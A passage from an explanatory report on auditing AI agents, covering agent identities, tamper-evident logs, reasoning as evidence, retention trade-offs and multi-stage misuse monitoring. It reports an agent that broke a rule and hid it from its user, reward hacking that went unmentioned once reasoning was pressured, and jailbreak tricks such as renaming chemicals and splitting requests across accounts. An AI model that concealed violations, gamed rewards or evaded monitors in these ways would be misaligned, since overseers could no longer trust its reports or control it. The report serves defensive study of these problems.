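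The effects field also matters because only the directory's own entry shows the second access right. The directory agent's tool call returned "success", and the helpdesk agent's message to Ortiz was true but incomplete.

### Why agents need their own identities

The source column in Ortiz's trace is useful only if each name belongs to one agent. If several agents and two administrators used an account called "helpdesk", the directory would record that "helpdesk" had added Ortiz to the group, and the investigator couldn't tell which of them did it. If the agent had logged in with Ortiz's own password, the record would show Ortiz giving herself access to bank details.

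Fisher reports that people now commonly hand their own credentials to agents. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. The problem also affects agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's account, because other systems can't distinguish the agent from the employee. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that a trusted identity can also make an attacker's actions look legitimate in the logs.

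Fixed access keys have a similar weakness, because a key shows only that the caller has it, not who the caller is. Fisher notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and even in logs. An agent's log should therefore identify the credential the agent used without containing the credential itself.

Fisher proposes giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived and narrow in scope. They can also include a cryptographic proof that the caller is the agent they belong to, so a thief can't use a stolen copy. Existing standards allow most of this inside a company. It is harder for consumer services, because a shop or a bank has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person.

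Booth, Fisher and others followed this up in October 2026 with design tenets for the systems that manage agent identities. The tenets and Fisher's post both grew out of a concept paper that NIST circulated for comment in February. That paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST's questions included how an organisation might identify its agents and what metadata it would need. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. For now, it wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position, which has to work out who is behind an agent attacking it.

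Academic proposals go further. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving an ID to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information about it, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends existing login standards so that an agent could prove who its user is, which agent it is, and what the user has allowed it to do. Neither scheme would expose an attacker who leaves the ID off, unless services refuse agents without one.

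Flanagan asks what these identifiers would reveal about the people agents act for. If an agent carried the same ID everywhere, shops, clinics and government offices could combine their records to track its user. Using a new ID for each task would make this harder, but the organisation that issued the ID could still link it to the user if an investigator had good reason to ask.

An action can be wrong even when the trace correctly identifies who took it. Every name in Ortiz's trace was accurate, and the directory agent had only the permission it needed for its task, but that task was to make the wrong change.

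### What a model's written reasoning adds

A deployer that receives a model's intermediate reasoning can log it alongside the tool calls. In Ortiz's case, the helpdesk agent might have written, "The note gives the group, so there is no need to look it up." With that line in the log, the investigator would have gone straight to entry 3 and seen why the agent skipped the check.

Reasoning can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial by Google and the data science site Kaggle, that received an unexpected response from a tool. Nobody was attacking it. In its reasoning, the model recognised that a rule in its standing instructions applied and that it could safely refuse. It broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user. An investigator could have found the violation by comparing the agent's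 actions with its instructions, but only the reasoning showed that the model hadn't misread the rule.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Some newer models can also shape their reasoning when asked. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

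Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google estimates how this affected the model's reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn credit for a task without really doing it, such as rigging the test that checks the work.

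During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% increase fairly measures the shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent shortcuts grew from about 11 to about 46.

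Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. The first run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to the models people use.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to make it reliable. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) gives a theoretical argument about an agent that earns a reward for finishing a task and a penalty whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the agent's average reward after penalties, training can favour reasoning in which the agent treats the rule as an obstacle and finds excuses for getting around it, even when nobody grades the reasoning.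 Google's second run doesn't settle whether ungraded reasoning is reliable, because a model can mention a shortcut openly and still give a misleading justification for it.

Investigators should therefore use reasoning to find leads and look for proof in the tool calls, approvals and effects. This matters most when there is little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue. Ortiz's investigator found proof in note 88 and the directory's change history, both of which would have been valid evidence without any recorded reasoning. The log should also state whether the developer supplied the full reasoning, a summary or an encrypted version. Otherwise an investigator could mistake a summary for the full text and conclude that the model's reasoning didn't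 include something that the summary left out.

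## Keeping logs complete, intact, private and usable

Ortiz's investigator could rely on the staff directory's entry because neither agent could edit it. Most of the other entries came from the agents' own software. If the helpdesk agent had administrator rights on the server that stored its log, it could delete the entry about note 88 while clearing disk space, and an attacker who hijacked the agent could do so on purpose. An agent's credentials should therefore never let it change or delete log entries, or turn off logging. A separate service, running under an account the agent can't use, should receive each entry as it is written and accept only additions.

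This leaves the people who run the log service, and anyone who steals their passwords. A hash chain makes their changes visible.

### A hash chain in three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives an unrelated one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the log service computes each entry's code from the new entry and the previous code together. Here is a chain for the invoice agent, with invented codes cut to four characters:

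| Entry | Record | What goes into the hash | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads invoice 204, for £1,900 | "Start" and record 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Emails the supplier to dispute the £1,900 | 7c1e and record 2 | b940 |
| 3 | Closes the task | b940 and record 3 | 2fd8 |

If an intruder changes "dispute" to "accept" in entry 2, an auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 7c1e for entry 1 but gets e35a for entry 2, where the log has b940. The intruder could replace b940 with e35a. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would give 61c7 instead of 2fd8. If the intruder replaces that code too, the whole chain is consistent again, and the auditor can't detect the change from the chain alone.

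The auditor can catch a full rewrite only if someone else holds a copy of 2fd8. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators save the latest code in an outside system that doesn't allow overwriting, which is called anchoring. Anchoring also exposes an intruder who deletes entries from the end of the log. The chain alone wouldn't reveal this, because entries 1 and 2 are still valid without the entries that followed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a similar design for robots, notes that the longer the time between anchors, the more recent history could be lost unnoticed, and suggests that high-risk systems anchor after every privileged action.

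### Events that never reached the log

If the invoice agent sends a second email and its software doesn't record it, the hash chain has no record of that email to protect. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the software around the model write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

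Logs also lose events without anyone tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the software refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Refused replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

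Careful reading misses many altered records. The researchers made a single change to each of 115 records, and the AI reader that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. The researchers kept the second log outside the agent's software, at the points where that software calls the model and acts on its surroundings, and checked each log against the other. In a test with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The alterations were mostly small, deliberate changes in a sandbox, so detection rates could be lower in a company where agents have more ways to act.

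Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that outside evidence is necessary. In one example, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases. If it confirms that "a person approved every email", it will be wrong in the second. Signatures don't help, because the agent's software would sign the same two entries either way.

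The outside record could come from a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. In a teaching example Zhao constructed, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record can't show which of these happened unless it also includes which program sent each email.

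To support the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent, an auditor has to match each email to an entry in the approval log. Disproving the claim takes only one email with no matching entry, provided the log is complete. If an hour of the log is lost, no one can tell whether the emails from that hour were approved.

Some products offered as audit trails don't try to ensure that every action is logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors its codes on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. A buyer offered "tamper-proof logs" should ask which other system records the agent's actions. The staff directory does so for the helpdesk agent, and the bank would for a payments agent.

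### How much to store

A model has no memory between calls, so the surrounding software sends it the context again at every step: the instructions, earlier messages and tool results. A simple logger that saves everything sent to the model therefore saves much of the same text hundreds of times. With illustrative figures of 1,000 tasks a day and 200 steps per task, the difference is large:

| | Full context at every step | Only the new text |
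|---|---|---|
| Size per step | 400 KB | 20 KB |
| Per day (200,000 steps) | 80 GB | 4 GB |
| Per year | About 29 TB | About 1.5 TB |

If the log stores only the new text from each step, an investigator has to reconstruct the full context the model saw. At 20 KB a step, the agent would reach 400 KB after 20 of its 200 steps, so its software must drop or condense older text as it goes. Joining the saved pieces together would therefore produce a context the model never saw. To prevent this, the log should record each time the software removes or summarises something. It can also store a hash of the full context at every step, so the investigator can check the reconstruction. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would add about 6 MB a day.

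Even 29 TB of logs fits on a few disks. Keeping the logs in a system that analysts can search immediately, and finding anything useful in them, costs more than the disks.

### The US government's second attempt

American federal agencies have already tried logging almost everything. After hackers got into federal networks through a SolarWinds software update, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memo M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021). The memo set four tiers of logging and gave agencies two years to reach the top one. Agencies had to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a briefing from Splunk, which sells logging software. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that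 20 of 23 agencies had missed the top-tier deadline.

On 22 May 2026 OMB replaced the memo with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. According to OMB, the old rules produced "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", which most agencies could neither manage nor afford. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Retrieval may take some preparation, such as moving files out of an archive. The memo covers operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) and systems that contractors run for agencies. It exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems.

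Each system gets a maturity level from 0 to 4, set by its weakest element. A system that doesn't meet Level 1 is at Level 0. The table gives three of the five elements. The other two are the inventory of equipment and the share of logging requirements covered by automatic alerts.

| Level | Equipment and software with usable logs | Retention | Protection of stored logs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
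| 1, Initial | 50% | Retrievable for 6 months | None beyond storage | 18 December 2026 |
| 2, Intermediate | 80% | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypted in storage | 16 February 2027 |
| 3, Advanced | 90% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Also encrypted in transit and regularly hashed | 6 July 2027 |
| 4, Optimal | 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Also temporary access rights and two approvals before disposal | None |

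A system can reach Level 3 with three months of searchable logs and still breach the memo's own six-month minimum, as Barmettler (2026) warns in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. The 2021 memo required hash checks, and alerts when logging stopped unexpectedly, at its first tier above zero. In the new model, hashing first appears at Level 3, so until July 2027 an agency can keep logs that someone could alter undetected.

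OMB cancelled the old memo at once but left much of the practical detail to a "logging reference architecture" that CISA had 90 days to write. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said agencies would have little reason to budget for logging in the meantime. CISA published the architecture on time, on 20 August, and the deadlines in the table run from that date. Agencies' logging plans were due on 18 November, according to *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026).

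CISA's logging architecture divides data into searchable, retrievable and immutable data. Nobody may alter the immutable data because it may serve as evidence. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA also warns against storing logs only in one expensive analysis platform, because the platform may change events as it ingests them and not keep the originals. If an agency uses AI to summarise its logs, CISA wants it to treat the summary as derived data and keep it linked to the original entries.

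M-26-14 discusses AI as something attackers use and as a tool for analysing logs, but it doesn't mention AI agents. Agents still fall under its general requirements, which include logs that show which identity performed an operation, what data it touched and whether anyone's privileges changed. In Ortiz's case, that would cover the change to her access rights but not the memory note that caused it. Barmettler, who writes for a contractor that sells assessments of agencies' readiness, reports that CISA goes further in its architecture and tells agencies to log prompts, outputs, and agents' decisions and actions.

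Fixed retention periods work less well for agent logs than for network logs. A note that an agent saves can cause an error two years later, after the agency has deleted the trace showing where the note came from. The simplest fix is to keep the original trace for as long as the agent keeps the note.

### When AI material becomes a federal record

Cybersecurity logs and federal records are separate legal categories, and an agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule approved by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, using an AI system doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether AI material is a record depends on whether the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it, builds it into its own systems or needs it for legal reasons.

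If an employee asks a chatbot background questions for a paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers, those answers are probably not records, even if the employee saved them. An audit trail of everything employees do on the agency's AI platform isn't automatically a record either, but if the security department captures part of it to investigate someone, that part becomes a record.

NARA lists five common uses of AI, such as drafting documents and summarising meetings, and none involves an agent that takes actions. Under the test, the helpdesk agent's trace might not become a record until someone investigates it, so records law may not stop the agency from deleting it before Ortiz notices the problem. Even a trace that is a record may not last, because the guidance lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, those used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists.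 That makes sense for the draft of a letter, but if an agent decides a benefit claim, its intermediate steps may be the only evidence of how it reached the decision. Until NARA's guidance covers agents, agencies would be wise to classify those steps as part of the case file.

### Personal data and secrets

A trace that is more useful to an investigator can also do more harm if it leaks. The helpdesk agent's log could contain claimants' bank details, and any agent that reads email will eventually read a password. A filter can replace passwords and access keys with labels before the log service stores them, and an investigator can still see that the agent read a password and which email it came from. Filters miss some secrets, so the stored text also needs encryption and tight limits on who can read it. The 2021 memo told agencies to record who viewed their logs and to review those records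 regularly, which takes little effort and discourages people from reading logs without a good reason.

*aiAuthZ* allows personal data to be deleted from a hash-chained log without breaking the chain. Removing text directly from an old entry would invalidate every later hash, so the service encrypts the sensitive text and calculates the chain from a hash of the original text, not from the encrypted copy. When the retention period ends, the service erases the encrypted copy and adds an entry recording the erasure. The log still shows what the agent decided and when.

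A hash alone doesn't hide short, predictable data. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so anyone with the hash could try them all within minutes. The log service can prevent this by hashing each number together with a long random value and erasing that value along with the text.

Some analysis of how people use an AI system doesn't require staff to read their conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early attempt at this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and the system discards groups with too few users. Analysts see only descriptions of the remaining groups. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation.

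Clio's privacy depended largely on models following instructions to leave details out. In 2025 Google researchers proposed a successor, Urania, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. This makes the results less detailed, especially about small groups. That is a serious drawback for detecting misuse, because such a system is designed to hide a lone person asking about a pathogen. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran a version of Clio that kept the link to individual accounts, and it let only a few authorised staff see the results.

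### Privacy against investigation

Under a zero-retention contract, a developer promises to store none of a customer's prompts or outputs. It can still run automatic checks while it handles a request, but it can't go back later to look for something the checks missed. A developer that keeps only flagged traffic can review that traffic later, but it still can't search the rest.

Supporters of zero-retention contracts have a good case. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. A log can leak, and its owner can't always decide who reads it. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The order didn't cover customers with zero-retention contracts. M-26-14 likewise tells agencies to give logs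 to CISA and the FBI on request when they suspect a break-in. Hospitals and law firms may also have confidentiality duties that prevent them from letting a supplier store their logs. If developers insist on storing them, these customers can run an open model on their own machines instead.

Investigators can reply that the people harmed by misuse never agreed to the contract. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when an OpenAI agent broke into it. An attacker can spread an operation over weeks of requests that each look harmless, and when a company discovers a new method of attack, it needs old traffic to find out who else has used it. A promise to keep no logs also appeals most to customers who have something to hide. Logs can protect innocent people too. Ortiz's manager would have taken the blame for a change he never saw if the text of the approval request had not been kept.

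Privacy objections are largely about who can read a log and for how long, while investigators mainly want a log to exist, so a compromise is possible. A developer could keep the full text encrypted for a fixed period, require two people and a written reason to open it, and keep a bare record of tool calls for longer. If a customer's duties rule out even that, the customer could keep the log instead, under the same conditions. For its most capable models, a developer could refuse to offer zero retention, as Anthropic did when it required 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5.

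How long to keep logs remains a trade-off between preserving evidence and protecting privacy. Services Australia took twelve weeks to learn of the agent that had opened its files. By then, a 30-day log would no longer have held the evidence unless someone had already set it aside. A one-year log would still have held it, but a breach of that log would expose about twelve times as many private conversations as a breach of a 30-day log.

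## Detecting misuse among millions of ordinary requests

A developer that has stored a month of traffic still has to find the harmful parts. A popular AI service handles millions of sessions a day, nearly all of them innocent, and no company could hire enough people to read them. The leading developers therefore run fast automatic checks on everything and reserve slower checks and human review for what the fast ones flag.

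### From a request to a suspended account

A customer might ask a model for a program to encrypt a company's files so that the customer can demand a ransom. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and the models usually do. Monitoring is for cases where a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around that training, succeeds.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes most of the sequence. A fast classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scans every conversation for two subjects: cybersecurity, and biology and chemistry. If either comes up, a slower model trained to apply safety policy compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The ransom program would reach the slower model, but a request for fake supplier invoices would not, because fraud falls outside both subjects. OpenAI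 would have to catch that request some other way.

Anthropic also runs classifiers during conversations. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a classifier that detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware can trigger extra instructions that steer the model away from helping, without ending the conversation.

Anthropic used to check prompts and responses separately, and attackers exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the response looked harmless by itself. Others scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble the question. Anthropic's newer classifier checks each response together with its prompt.

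Another kind of check uses activations, the thousands of internal numbers a model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Anthropic's probe averages the score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

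*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on Google's models, cites research in which probes often detected problems earlier than text classifiers did. However, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that probes are less accurate on their own, so developers often pair them with a second model. In OpenAI's higher-risk settings, a suspicious pattern of activations pauses the answer on the user's screen while another check determines whether to block it or let it continue. In Anthropic's system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier, and the final score combines the two. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

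All these checks work on a single exchange or conversation. To find misuse that builds up slowly, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions, as in its Clio system, and then analyse the summaries for signs of misuse across an account, such as an automated propaganda operation. Investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use and with outside reports of attacks. Some patterns appear only in stored traffic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work.

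At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban it, and may take further steps in serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

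| Stage | What it examines | What can follow | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier or probe | Every message, or the model's activations | A pause or a closer check | Before the user has the full answer |
| Second model | Exchanges the first stage flagged | A block, extra instructions or a switch to a weaker model | Usually before the user has the full answer |
| Session review | Summaries of many interactions | An alert about the account | After the answer |
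| Account linking | Patterns across accounts and weeks | An investigation of the whole group | After the answer |
| Human review | Alerts and the evidence behind them | A warning, restriction, suspension, ban or referral | After the answer |

The later stages can still prevent harm. Someone who has obtained ransomware still has to get it into a company's network, and a quick reviewer might warn the company first. Reviewers have much less time when an agent carries out the attack itself, because each tool call may do damage as soon as it runs.

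### Ten harmful sessions in ten million

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the harmful share of all sessions, is one in a million. Suppose also that a monitor has 95% recall, meaning it catches 95% of harmful sessions, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. The monitor will catch 9.5 harmful sessions a day on average and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand will be genuine.

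A second stage can re-examine those alerts. If it has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it keeps 90% of the 9.5 genuine alerts and 1% of the 10,000 false ones:

| | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9.5 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| After the second stage | About 8.6 | About 100 | 1 in 13 |

The general formula, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, is:

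genuine share of alerts = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For two stages, *r* is the product of the two recalls (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and *f* is the product of the two false positive rates (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001). When harm is this rare, lowering the false positive rate raises the genuine share far more than improving recall does. Perfect recall at both stages would raise the share only from about 8% to 9%, while halving the false positive rate of either stage would raise it to about 15%.

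Multiplying the rates assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. A harmless session that the first stage wrongly flags must be no more likely than other harmless sessions to be wrongly flagged by the second, and the same must hold for harmful sessions that the stages miss. This probably isn't true of real monitors. A student's essay on the history of computer viruses could trigger both stages for the same reason. In the worst case, the second stage would flag all 10,000 of the first stage's false alerts, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless traffic overall. The number of harmful sessions caught would stay between 8.5 and 9. A developer should measure the second stage's false positive rate on sessions the first stage has already flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic.

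Combining different kinds of monitor should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. But they measured the correlation on attempted jailbreaks, so we don't know whether a probe and a classifier would flag the same innocent students.

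The invented rates are realistic in size. If Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate for queries also applied to sessions, its system would flag 5,000 of the 10 million sessions. With only 10 harmful sessions to find, nearly all of those flags would be false. The base rate of misuse is the least certain number, because a developer can count only the misuse it finds. With 100 harmful sessions a day instead of 10, almost half of the final alerts would be genuine.

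### Thresholds, reviewers and automatic blocks

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alert. Lowering the threshold flags more sessions, both harmful and harmless. The table shows three possible thresholds for the first stage, with the second stage unchanged. The table is based on careful reviews of half an hour each, so one reviewer can handle 14 alerts in a seven-hour day.

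| First-stage threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful sessions caught after both stages | False alerts after both stages | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 8.9 | 1,000 | 73 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 8.6 | 100 | 8 |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 7.2 | 10 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 67 false alerts for each extra harmful session caught. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 2,500, which take about 1,250 hours to review. Few companies would do that much review to catch one more spammer, but it could be worthwhile if the session might help someone start an epidemic. It therefore makes sense to set separate thresholds for different harms.

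The threshold should also depend on how many alerts the team can review. Suppose reviewers can handle only 50 alerts a day and take them in no particular order. At the middle threshold, they would reach fewer than half of the alerts and find about 3.9 harmful sessions, while at the high threshold they would review every alert and find 7.2. An understaffed team can therefore find more harmful sessions by raising the threshold, or by ranking its alerts and reviewing the most suspicious first.

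Whether a developer should act without waiting for a reviewer depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the developer could undo it. With one alert in 13 genuine, automatic suspension would shut out about 100 innocent users a day. Briefly pausing an answer does very little harm to an innocent user, so a developer can do it on much weaker evidence. Blocking a single response requires more evidence than a pause but less than a suspension. Automatic blocks are most useful where harm would occur before any reviewer could act, while lasting penalties can usually wait for a reviewer.

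Anthropic has accepted many false positives for its most capable public models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The system sends a blocked request to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, so the user still gets an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. If the remainder was close to 5%, a service with 10 million sessions a day would switch models in nearly 500,000 of them. Classifiers that trigger this often are tolerable for choosing which model answers, but suspending users on the same basis would be absurd.

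Users are more likely to tolerate having a request rejected or downgraded if they know it has happened. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it did this over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

A better classifier can reduce false positives without losing much recall, which moving the threshold can't do. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

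### Work that is split up or moved elsewhere

The 95% recall in the example applies to sessions that are recognisably harmful. If an attacker divides a job into 50 requests that look exactly like ordinary ones, the first stage has only a 0.1% chance of flagging each request, which is its false positive rate. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Examining each request more carefully won't help much, because the harm comes from combining them.

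By contrast, an attacker who keeps repeating an obvious request is easy to find. If the monitor blocks each attempt with 95% probability, the attacker will need an average of 20 attempts to get through and will trigger an average of 19 alerts. Reviewing whole accounts exposes this persistence, and it can sometimes also reveal that separate requests are parts of one task.

Attackers can respond by using many accounts. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Developers can look for shared payment details or near-identical prompts, but careful attackers can avoid both. If they also use several companies' models, as the attacker who targeted the Mexican government did, no single developer can see all of the activity.

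Counting alerts per account also creates a problem for innocent people, because some of them trigger far more false alerts than others. A security tester who breaks into systems with their owners' permission may trigger the same classifier every day. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" for work that can serve either attack or defence, and offers verified defenders a separate route through trusted access. It also lets businesses that build on its models attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the service's other users.

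Anyone with suitable hardware can download an openly released model, remove its safety training and run it where the developer can't see, so none of the stages in the pipeline applies. A cloud company that runs open models for customers can add its own classifiers, but a determined attacker can avoid them by using private machines.

The benefit of blocking a request therefore depends on what people can do without the developer's model. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same ones, including Kimi K2.7, from a family of openly released Chinese models. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but the general point holds. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. Anthropic explains that a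 jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have scored as serious, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

While a closed model is more capable than open models, monitoring it can still delay attackers and give defenders time to fix weaknesses. Once an open model catches up, most of the remaining evidence of misuse is in the networks that attackers enter and with the suppliers they buy from.

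### What companies tell each other

A user banned by one developer can open an account with another the same day. Developers warn each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers threats to the models, newly discovered dangerous capabilities, and flaws such as jailbreaks.

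Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum also planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership. But it defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A fraudster who pays for an account and asks a series of innocent-looking questions may do neither, so it isn't clear that the agreement covers a warning about that person.

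Legal, commercial and security concerns limit how much developers share with each other about misuse. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and companies want to protect their intellectual property, so the Frontier Model Forum had to build legal and technical safeguards for both. Customer contracts and privacy law limit what a developer can reveal about a user. A detailed description of a jailbreak can also help attackers if it leaks. In an issue brief, the Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, and pointed to cybersecurity, where companies have more mature arrangements for exchanging intelligence about attackers.

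False alerts are another reason for caution. If developers shared every alert left after the second stage in the example, they would report about 100 innocent users a day along with 8.6 guilty ones, and one company's mistake could get someone blocked by all of them. Sharing only techniques and confirmed cases is much safer.

Companies may share detection methods more readily when they are the victims. *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect rivals that train models on the three companies' outputs. This copying costs them money, whereas most victims of fraud or hacking are outsiders.

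In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Its public reports also help other developers, but they are a poor guide to how common misuse is. The September report deliberately describes the most notable cases, and it can't include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. Apart from one case of copying, none of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, which had been on general sale for only part of the period.

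### Objections to watching everyone

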